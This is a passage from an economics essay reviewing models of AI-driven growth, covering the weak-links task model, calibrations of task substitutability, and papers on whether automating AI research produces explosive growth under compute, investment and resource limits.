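In each calibration, the outcome depends on what happens to the last few tasks. If people keep 3% of tasks permanently, labour eventually receives all income and growth falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If machines take over every task by some date, capital receives all income and growth explodes. If the fraction of tasks people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share of income settles at 36% or 37%. Growth then keeps rising for a very long time in the business calibration and explodes in the computer calibration.

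In the business calibration, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years because they differ only in the last 3% of tasks, and people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, getting from 19% down to 3% takes 109 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it takes 44 years. The simulations get there somewhat sooner because the pace of automation rises. A forecast for 2050 in this calibration therefore doesn't depend on whether machines will ever do the last 3% of tasks, and nothing that happens before then would show which path the economy is on.

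### Why one economy explodes and the other doesn't

Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in an index, Φ, which works like γ in the earlier model. Suppose total output is 1% higher. Firms spend 1% more on research, and the stock of ideas eventually rises by λ/(1 − φ) per cent, here a third of a per cent. Every 1% more ideas makes people 0.5% better at their tasks. It makes machines e% better, where e is 4.13 in the business calibration and 9.96 in the computer calibration. With α for capital's share, the next round's gain in output is

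Φ = [λ/(1 − φ)] · [0.5 + e · α/(1 − α)]

The factor α/(1 − α) weights machines' improvement by capital's share and includes the extra investment that follows.

With α settling at just over 36%, Φ is 0.95 for the business calibration and 2.06 for the computer calibration. As with γ, growth explodes if the index is above 1. Below 1, growth settles at

Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. For Φ = 0.95 and n = 1%, this comes to 19% a year. It is a peculiar result, since the "business as usual" economy ends up growing more than nine times as fast as today. But because Φ is so close to 1, the economy takes an extremely long time to get there. Growth is also semi-endogenous here, so the 19% requires the population to keep growing by 1% a year.

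Whether the business economy explodes could easily go either way. Φ passes 1 if capital's share settles above 38% instead of at 36%, and the share was 42% in 2023. In their January slides, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and got Φ = 1.40, so growth exploded even though people always kept some tasks, as a shrinking fraction of the total. By their approximation, the explosion took 178 years. That version put income 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060, compared with 3% and 13% in the March version. Changing σ has a large effect on the model's distant future but little effect on the next 40 years, because the model has to reproduce the same past growth whatever σ is.

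The computer calibration is much more sensitive. Jones's May 2026 slides show a faster version called "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In this version, growth reaches 13% in 2040, compared with 9.6% in the March paper, and income in 2050 is 23.5 times the trend level rather than 7.4 times.

This calibration starts with growth of 4.2% around 2020, twice the actual US rate. Machines across the economy have not been improving as they did in the computer industry, so the calibration's dates are better read as years counted from when that improvement begins. Growth would approach 10% about 20 years after that point, and income would become infinite within 40 years.

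Jones and Tonetti regard the two calibrations as extremes and expect something in between. Jones writes that growth speeds up only after AI has automated "the vast majority of the weak links", and could then exceed 5% a year. Moll and Imas (2026) also take an intermediate view in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but consider 4% to 5% growth a much more reasonable baseline than 10% for the next 10 to 15 years.

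According to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article, Jones, an economist, went on leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to work for the AI company Anthropic, which contacted him after he had finished writing the article. This may matter to readers who suspect economists of playing down AI or AI companies of talking it up.

### How good is the evidence that σ is below 1?

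Jones and Tonetti have no direct measurement of how well one task substitutes for another, so they rely mainly on estimates of how well capital substitutes for labour. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues finds an average elasticity of 0.3, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these are upper bounds on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When wages rise, firms can respond by handing more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look like better substitutes than the tasks themselves are.

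That is a good argument for σ being below 1, but it doesn't show that σ is as low as 0.3. If σ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, perfect AI for all cognitive work could raise output by anywhere from 19% to 158%, even if everyone else stays in their old jobs.

Computers' share of value added has dropped from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though people found many new uses for them. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen, so its fall is also fairly strong evidence that computing and other tasks are complements.

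Weak links would also explain a puzzle in the productivity statistics. Splitting TFP growth into changes in a labour multiplier and a capital multiplier implies that the capital multiplier fell by 1.0% a year in private business over 73 years. Taken literally, this means that machines got worse. In the task model with σ below 1, automation itself lowers the capital multiplier, so the multiplier can fall even while each machine improves.

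High values of σ also give absurd results in the accounting exercise. At σ = 0.75, which the January slides include, baseline progress in private business is at most −4.3% a year. That would mean people's skill at given tasks, together with everything else in the baseline, has fallen by more than 95% since 1950. Something must be wrong, but it could be ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation rather than σ.

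All these estimates come from economies where relative prices changed moderately, but the infinite-automation formula assumes that σ stays the same however abundant a task becomes. People may well redesign products and whole industries around something almost free, which would make tasks better substitutes over time. I know of no good way to estimate this effect in advance, and the 8,000-fold gain in the last column of the first table shows how much it could matter.

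### The dispute over weak links

Dominic Coey responded to the January version in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Coey accepts the paper as a reasonable account of past growth, but objects that a growth economist would have known its building blocks ten years ago and that none of them is specific to AI.

One of Coey's complaints is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey argues that in reality the tasks holding the economy back would become very expensive, so companies would aim their research at them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) has a similar mechanism, in which machines learn from data and, if tasks are poor substitutes, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data. The lagging tasks then catch up, and automation keeps spreading.

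The incentive to automate these tasks has existed for generations. Nursing, teaching and building have long been getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and anyone who automated them would have become very rich. The historical pace of automation already includes the efforts of everyone who tried, so research directed at these tasks will raise that pace only if AI makes such efforts more successful than they used to be.

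Coey also doubts that past parameter values will continue to hold. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ. A modest rise in φ, from −2 to −1, would raise Φ in the business calibration from 0.95 to 1.43, and growth would eventually explode. But Φ is about that high in the January slides, where the explosion was more than a century and a half away. Better research wouldn't bring fast growth within a few decades unless machines also took over tasks more quickly. Another of Coey's objections is that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* includes such loops and finds that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

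Another suggestion is to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, as a third way of doing each task, alongside people and machines. This changes the equations less than it seems to, because the model already treats as a machine anything that people can build more of and use in place of a person. The important difference would be that a single system might take over thousands of the remaining tasks.

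Finally, Coey argues that people often work with AI on a task instead of handing it over. In the model, better computers never make people better at their own tasks. If they did, the weak links would improve faster than 0.5% a year, and even an economy with permanent human tasks would keep growing at a higher rate. Jones and Tonetti can partly answer this by dividing tasks more finely, so that the computer does some pieces and the person does others. That works for a doctor who lets AI write the notes, but less well for a teacher whose explanations improve because of what AI has pointed out.

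Jones and Tonetti also keep the list of tasks fixed. Every task is something people have always done, and inventions only provide new ways to do it. For example, farmers have tilled the soil by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti chose this partly because adding another essential task can lower output when tasks are weak links, which makes little sense for an invention. They also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and report that it is much more complicated but makes many of the same predictions.

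Changes to the list of tasks that AI cannot do could raise or lower growth. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, stresses that innovation creates new tasks for people and that firms rearrange jobs after automating parts of them. New human tasks would add weak links that hold growth back. But new products can also make an old weak link unnecessary, as recordings did for many live performances. And some human tasks may hold back little else. Professional sport, for example, could stay human forever without slowing factories in which robots build robots, although it might take up a growing share of GDP.

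Most of the disagreement about the next 20 years comes down to the speed of automation. With capital's share constant and the unexplained drag gone, output per person in the model grows by roughly

0.5% + θ / (1 − σ)

At σ = 0.3, growth of 5% a year requires machines to take over 3.2% of the remaining tasks every year, about twice the historical pace. Growth of 10% requires them to take over 6.7% a year, and growth of 30% requires 21%. If machines did 81% of tasks in 2023, they would do 95% by 2043 at the pace needed for 10% growth, compared with 86% at the historical pace.

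Jones argues for patience because automation usually takes longer than the first successes suggest. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

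Both examples involve systems built for one purpose. An AI that can learn most cognitive tasks, and robots that can learn most physical ones, would break the pattern behind the 1.7%. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they can't show whether that is happening. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including calming a patient with dementia during a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. If general-purpose robots could do such work at a reasonable cost in the 2030s, the business calibration would be far too slow, even with σ at 0.3.

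## Can AI research outrun diminishing returns to ideas?

Jones and Tonetti's simulations use the same value of φ, −2, for all research, so ideas quickly get harder to find in every field. Research on computer chips and AI has progressed much faster than research in general, and AI companies are trying to automate it first. An acceleration could therefore start there and spread to the rest of the economy, even if new ideas in most other fields keep getting harder to find.

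### How fast ideas get harder to find

The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). They define research productivity as the growth rate in a field divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers used to raise crop yields by 2% a year and it now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved. To count researchers, they mostly divide research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

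The best-known case in Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) is Moore's law. They estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase in effort was small compared with the gain. At the growth rate they use, about 35% a year, the number of transistors on a chip rose roughly three-million-fold over the same period.

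To compare fields, one has to ask how much harder research gets for a given amount of progress. With λ at 1,

1 − φ = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly progress

For chips this is 7% / 35%, or 0.2. These are some of the estimates in the 2017 draft:

| Field | Research productivity per year | 1 − φ |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
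| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
| Sales of listed firms, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The two values for each crop come from two versions of the calculation. In the second version, cotton research even became more productive. The published estimate for the whole economy is 3.1, slightly lower than in the draft. At that value, once the economy's productivity doubles, the next 1% improvement takes 8.6 times as much research. For chips, once the number of transistors doubles, the next 1% improvement takes only 15% more research.

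The economy-wide figure is rough because Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by investment in intellectual property, which includes films and music, and compare it with TFP growth, which can change for reasons unrelated to research. Total research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s, but growth hasn't risen with it. They use this to answer the objection that research gets harder within each product line but stays easy overall because people keep inventing new lines. If that were true, growth should have risen with total research effort.

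Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that productivity growth may instead be slow because ideas have become harder to sell. If so, 3.1 overstates how hard ideas are to find, but this would do little to support predictions of explosive growth. Even if AI produced far more inventions, they would have the same trouble reaching the market, so they would add less to output than the models predict.

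### Two loops instead of one

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, builds these differences into a growth model. It gives 1 − φ a value of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for all other research.

The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field helps research in the others. Better software lets each chip do more research, and better chips run more AI researchers, who can work on software, chips or anything else. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more machines and research.

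A simplified version shows how the loops combine. In this version, σ and λ are 1, the number of people is constant, and people invest a constant share of output. Machine labour, the total work AI can do, equals the number of chips times the performance of each chip times the efficiency of the software.

Suppose machine labour rises by 1%. If AI does a share β₁ of software research, software research rises by β₁ per cent and software eventually improves by β₁/1 per cent. Hardware improves by β₂/0.2 per cent and other technology by β₃/3.1 per cent, where β₂ and β₃ are AI's shares of those kinds of research. Finally, if AI does a share β₄ of the work of producing goods and services, output rises directly by β₄ per cent. Output also rises with other technology, and higher output buys more chips. All four effects increase machine labour again, so growth explodes if

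β₁/1 + β₂/0.2 + β₃/3.1 + β₄ > 1

The left-hand side, like γ in the one-sector model, is the further percentage increase that a 1% increase produces after one pass through the feedback loops.

| What AI automates | Left-hand side | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | β | 100%, exactly on the edge |
| Hardware research only | 5β | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6β | 17% |
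| All research and production | 7.3β | 14% |

The paper reports the same thresholds for the first three cases and 13% for the last. If there were a single research sector, with 1 − φ = 3.1 and the same share β in research and production, the threshold would be 76%.

Most of this difference comes from chips, which contribute 5 of the 7.3 in the last row because research on them has had such weak diminishing returns. Economists argue most about the economy-wide estimate of 3.1, but replacing it with the 1.1 from the firms' sales would lower the threshold only from 14% to 13%. By contrast, if 1 − φ for hardware were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold would rise to 30%.

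There are good reasons to doubt that hardware research will stay so easy. Transistors can't shrink forever, and some experts think today's chip technology is approaching its physical limits. Chip research also needs laboratories and expensive equipment, which AI researchers would have to share.

The low thresholds also depend on σ being 1. Engineers have used software to lay out circuits and check designs for decades. If that counts as automating a fifth of the tasks in hardware research, growth should have exploded long ago. When σ is 1, β is also the share of the research budget that goes to machine labour, and that may still be below 20%. But then the threshold is the share of their research budgets that chip companies would have to spend on AI, and automating a fifth of their tasks wouldn't necessarily be enough to reach it. σ may instead be below 1, and then automating 20% of anything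 would give at most a one-off boost.

### A singularity in six years

The paper's simulation assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. Starting from recent trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

In the simplified condition, software contributes 1, hardware 0.25, other research about 0.02 and production 0.05, for a total of 1.32. Software alone only reaches the threshold of 1, so growth explodes because of the small amount of automation elsewhere. If 1 − φ for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.98 and growth would not explode.

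It happens so quickly because the starting growth rate is so high. The efficiency of AI software has been more than doubling every year, while the economy has grown by 2% or 3% a year. The six years start only once AI has automated all software research, and don't include the time until then.

According to the abstract, bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. With σ below 1, this condition is important.

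In software research with 1 − φ = 1, research effort has to double every time software doubles, or growth will slow down. If the number of human researchers is fixed and machine labour is unlimited, effective research at σ = 0.5 is proportional to 1/(1 − β)², where 1 − β is the share of tasks left to people. To keep growth from slowing, that share has to shrink by 29% for every doubling of software. At σ = 0.3, it has to shrink by 38%.

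If software doubles every eight months and σ = 0.5, AI has to take over about 40% of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate for American business since 1950 has been 1.7%. Even 40% a year would produce only steady growth. For growth to keep accelerating, software has to keep doubling faster, so AI's takeover of the remaining tasks has to keep speeding up too. Weak links don't rule this out, but they make an explosion much harder to achieve than the 13% threshold suggests.

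### Does software research pay for itself?

Software's returns to research are close to the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress, so their exact value matters a lot. Researchers usually express these returns as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles, which is λ/(1 − φ) in the idea production function. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates when the returns are above 1 and slows down when they are below 1.

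The next table gives central estimates from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) and from the comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last column assumes that λ is 1.

| Kind of software | Returns | Change in growth rate when software doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | −13% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | +7% |
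| Computer vision | 1.26 | +15% |
| Language models | 1.89 | +39% |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | +64% |

The estimates for AI models are above 1 but uncertain. The range is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every eight months. Suppose fully automated research starts at that pace. With returns of 1.89, modelled software efficiency becomes infinite after about two years, and with 1.26 after about five. With returns of 0.83, the growth rate halves in five years, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in that time. Even returns below 1 could therefore give AI a very large one-off boost.

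Most of these estimates measure efficiency, meaning the same performance for less computing power. Davidson and colleagues point out that research also makes AI more capable, which raises the returns, while limited computing power for experiments lowers them. An estimate they cite that accounts for both puts the returns at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is too wide to tell with much confidence whether the returns are above or below 1.

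Davidson and colleagues also estimate returns for chip technology, starting from about 5, which is equivalent to the 0.2 in the network model. They lower this to 3 because people's thinking is only about 60% of what goes into chip research, double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI, and then reduce it to 4 because the easy improvements are running out. For building chip factories with robots, they expect returns of at least 1, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. The returns of the different loops add up, as in the condition above.

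| Loops involved | Their odds that AI progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | 50% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | 90% |

These odds are judgements from what Davidson and colleagues call a rough research note, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Their ranking is more informative than the numbers. A software explosion could be the fastest, because nobody has to build anything physical, but it is the least certain. Explosions that involve factories are more likely to sustain themselves, but they take longer to get going and need much more investment.

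### Could AI research run out of computing power?

AI systems that do research need computers both to think and to test their ideas. In past data, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments both grew quickly. If AI suddenly supplied a million more researchers while the number of chips stayed the same, most of those researchers might have to wait to run experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines the case where AI can fully replace human researchers and the amount of hardware is fixed. Here σ measures how easily researchers' thinking can replace computing power in experiments. The last column applies the paper's conditions to software with φ = 0 and λ = 1, the values that put software at the threshold in the network model.

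| Elasticity | Condition for explosive progress | Software with φ = 0 and λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| σ < 1 | φ > 1 | No explosion |
| σ = 1 | φ + λ × weight of researchers > 1 | No explosion |
| σ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 | On the edge |

If σ is below 1, an explosion therefore requires φ above 1. But then a constant number of human researchers would already be enough to cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

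One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power can replace researchers, is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by greatly increasing computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are good substitutes. This method puts σ at 2.58, high enough for a software explosion to be possible.

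But AI models also became much larger. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, each experiment became more expensive even though computing power became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, their estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

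Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power went into research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of full-size experiments stays constant over time, which is a particular problem for the second estimate. They warn that it "could be badly wrong".

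The second version nevertheless describes a real problem. Some methods work well in small models and fail in large ones, so companies have to test them at close to full size. AI researchers could reduce this need by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones. If they could predict the results of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. But in the model this would be a one-off gain. To avoid the bottleneck permanently, they would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments.

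Suppose half of research spending goes on computing power and σ is 0.5. Unlimited AI labour would then at most double effective research. If 1 − φ is 1, the stock of software ideas would end up at most twice as large as it would otherwise be, and the boost could be over within a few years. This limit applies only while the number and quality of chips stay the same, so it is a much stronger argument against an explosion within months than against one that lasts a decade and includes new chip factories.

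Other kinds of research have their own bottlenecks. A clinical trial has to follow patients for months or years, and a telescope has to be built before anyone can analyse its data. In a 2025 paper on AI in research and development, Benjamin Jones argues that the effect of AI depends on what share of research tasks it can do and how well it does them, and that bottlenecks limit the gain from doing a few tasks extremely well. For example, if AI does half the work in a project ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise this only to 2, but having it do three quarters of the work ten times as fast would raise it to 3.1.

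### More AI researchers or better ones?

Many models of a software explosion count AI researchers by the amount of work they do, so doubling the number of copies of an AI system is worth the same as doubling its efficiency. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects that by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

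Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of a chip on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people can't keep up with the tasks AI still can't do, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more kinds of work.

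The required speed depends on how fast research effort has been growing. For efficiency, the ratio is

growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

For capability it is

yearly shrinkage of the human share of tasks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

An explosion requires both ratios to be above 1. Tadepalli measures growth in research effort by the growth in staff at leading AI companies, a factor of about 2.4 a year. Efficiency has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. In continuous rates, these are 0.86 and 0.92. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07, which is barely enough for an explosion.

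Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people. He attributes 46% of the progress to software and the rest to more computing power. With σ at 0.61, the capability ratio is 3.45, well above 1.

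Tadepalli then varies all the inputs within plausible ranges. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. In 37% only capability improves fast enough, and in 7% only efficiency does. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and on a model that leaves out computing power for experiments, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Including that computing power would probably lower the figure.

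The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty. The estimates from Tadepalli's four sources are 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year. The lowest excludes improvements that help only larger models, though these made up most of the gains in that study. Using each estimate alone would give efficiency ratios between 0.1 and 1.4. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth leads to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

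The capability estimate is less secure than it looks. Taken literally, it means that in one year AI becomes able to do 92% of the research work that still needed people at the start, or 69% counting only the progress due to software. At the 92% rate, people would be essential for less than a thousandth of that work after three years. This seems much too fast. METR's tests use well-defined tasks, but AI researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking. Longer tasks also aren't always harder to automate. But even if the estimate is three times too high, the capability ratio is still slightly above 1.

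The model may also understate what AI could do. Once AI can do a task, the model treats any further improvement in quality as efficiency, but a system with much better judgement than any human researcher might be worth more than any number of ordinary ones. Ord makes a similar criticism of models that measure only efficiency and suggests calling the result a "labour explosion". He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI companies can always choose to make their systems more intelligent as well as cheaper to run.

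Ord also shows that the usual equations make the outcome look more clear-cut than it is. In those equations, the growth rate of AI is proportional to its level raised to some power, so any acceleration leads to infinity at a finite date. If the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of the level, progress keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date. When returns are close to 1, as they seem to be for software, the form of the equation could determine whether the explosion is Type I or Type II, and past data are too noisy to show which form is right.

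METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a research note on a joint paper with other economists, identifies the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the loop. It lists several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. METR therefore can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration in AI's capabilities. This conclusion is reasonable because plausible estimates for software fall on both sides of the threshold.

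### From better AI to higher output

An explosion in AI software doesn't necessarily make the economy grow faster. Whitfill and Wu's model and Tadepalli's both contain algorithms, chips and researchers, but no goods or services. The explosions they describe could in principle happen inside one company's data centres while GDP kept growing by 2% a year. The network model does include output, but AI's effect on output depends on how much of production AI does and how well it can replace the rest.

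Suppose AI does 5% of the work of producing goods and services, measured by its share of income, and the amount of machine labour then grows a millionfold. If σ is 1, output doubles, which adds about 12 percentage points a year to growth if it happens over six years. If σ is 0.5, output rises by only 5%, and adding more machine labour after that would have almost no effect. These figures leave out the investment and further research that higher output would pay for, but they show that a software singularity could either transform the economy or give it a small one-off boost, depending on σ.

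If AI became a million times as abundant, it would probably do more than 5% of the work. Companies would use it for many more tasks, and AI researchers could work on robots, medicines and cheaper energy. A software explosion could therefore have a large effect on GDP even if tasks are poor substitutes, but only if the improvement carries over to other kinds of work. One reason METR gives for why an acceleration could fizzle out is that AI's new capabilities may be specific to research and development.

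The other route is to automate production itself, which doesn't depend on the returns to software research. Trammell and Korinek emphasise this route in the 2025 revision of their survey. A fairly ordinary AI system that could run and repair robots might make it possible, while one that designed better AI but couldn't help to build a chip factory would not.

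## Could investment, resources or demand stop an acceleration?

Suppose robots could do all the work of producing goods and services, including building more robots. Growth would then depend on how fast machines reproduce. In the AK economy described earlier, the growth rate is

s · A − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest, A is the yearly output per dollar of machines and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The table assumes that 5% of machines wear out each year.

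| Output per dollar of machines (A) | Growth if people invest 21% | Investment needed for 10% growth | Investment needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (today's ratio) | 2% | 45% of output | impossible |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 16% | 15% | 35% |
| 2 | 37% | 7.5% | 18% |

Even full automation doesn't guarantee 30% annual growth. If people kept investing 21% of output, machines would have to produce their own value in about seven months for the economy to grow that fast. Chips make this harder because they last only about three years. If all capital wore out that fast and took a year to produce its own value, people would have to invest 63% of output to reach 30% growth.

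*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, approaches the question through the cost of an AI worker. Without any technical progress, growth of 30% requires a saving rate of at least

(cost of an AI worker / $150,000)^0.7

One estimate put the cost of matching a human brain at $15,000 at the chip prices of the time, which gives a saving rate of 20%, well within the normal range. If 30% of the equipment wears out each year, the saving rate doubles to 40%.

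But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the right number is ten times higher, people would have to save everything they earn. Chip prices had been halving every 2.5 years, and at that rate, eight more years of falling prices would make up for the error. The $15,000 also leaves out robot bodies, and industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, the formula would give a saving rate of 83%.

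### Would people invest enough?

A higher return gives people a reason to invest more, but it also makes them richer in future, which is a reason to spend more now. The standard model of saving weighs the two like this:

growth of consumption = (return on investment − impatience) / x

Here x measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. At x = 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If machines return 40% a year and impatience is 4%, people would choose 18% growth. Machines would have to return 64% for people to choose 30% growth.

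If machines also keep improving, the return keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek show that saving then can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating unless x rises towards infinity as people get richer, which would mean that people stop wanting more.

This can start even if machines can't do everything. Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy in which robots build robots but consumer goods still need people. The number of robots could then grow explosively without living standards doing the same. If σ is 1 in consumer goods and capital's share there is one third, 16% annual growth in the number of machines raises consumption by only 5.3% a year. If σ is below 1, consumption eventually grows only as fast as people's own productivity.

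Expensive robots would delay fast growth rather than prevent it. In another of Trammell and Korinek's examples, firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds

cost of a robot × α / (1 − α)

where α is capital's share. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures put US capital at about $424,000 per worker. If a robot that could do any job cost $1 million and α were one third, the threshold would be $500,000, which the United States would reach in eight years at 2% growth. At $10 million per robot, it would take 125 years. Rising wages eventually make the robot worthwhile even if it never gets cheaper.

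Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions. The effect of automating research alone is less certain but could be large at first. They calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling every ten months. Six more doublings, all used for research, would make total research effort 65 times as large. With 1 − φ at 3, the stock of ideas would eventually quadruple, but without further growth in research effort this would be a one-off boost.

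### Growth at the speed of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work with enough computing power. Robots count as part of the computing system. The paper divides work into bottleneck work, without which output can't keep growing, and supplementary work, the amount of which can stay fixed without the work becoming ever more valuable. Food, energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

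As computing power grows, AI takes over all the bottleneck work. Output then becomes

Y = A · (Q + H) + N

where Q is computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace the people who still work alongside AI, and N is the output of people in supplementary jobs. H and N are limited, so output eventually grows at the same rate as Q. People may still do some jobs forever, but these jobs don't hold growth back.

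Work that still needs humans won't necessarily limit growth if people are willing to do without more of it, however rich they get. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could usually make up for a missing human touch. Even someone who prefers people might be better served by an AI system with the skills of the world's best therapists, available at any hour, than by an ordinary human therapist.

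The model also implies that computing power is still far below that of human brains. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, eight billion people have about 800 times the computing power of those Nvidia chips. Closing the gap would take eight years if capacity keeps doubling every ten months, or 16 years if the brain performs 10^18 operations a second, the top of Restrepo's range. Until then, Q is small compared with H, so even very fast growth in computing adds little to output in this formula. The real effect could come sooner, because companies would first use AI where it saves the most labour per chip.

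Restrepo finds no singularity, even when AI does research. But the basic model takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas in models that predict explosive growth, higher output pays for more machines. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether faster economic growth would make the supply of chips grow faster too.

In Epoch AI's simulation model GATE, spending on chips and AI training increases the share of tasks AI can do, which raises output and pays for more chips. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in the default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks.

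The earlier formula for labour's multiplier makes these numbers less surprising. With GATE's default σ of about 0.61, automating 30% of tasks and moving the displaced workers to the remaining tasks makes labour 2.5 times as productive. If capital keeps up, output grows by about 20% a year if this happens within five years, but by less than 5% a year if it takes 20. With σ at one third, the same automation over five years gives growth of 11% a year. Fast growth at 30% automation is therefore mainly a one-off boost, and it depends on workers and capital moving as quickly as the software improves.

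### Electricity, chips and land

Companies have increased their computing power partly by spending much more on it. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of five large technology firms at $380 billion in 2025 and about twice that in 2026. If the total kept doubling every year, it would reach a quarter of today's US GDP in a little over three years. After that, computing power could keep growing as fast only if chips got cheaper more quickly or the economy grew much faster.

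Supplies for data centres are already tight. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that prices have risen for products they need, such as memory chips. Slow grid connections or shortages of power equipment could also hold data centres back.

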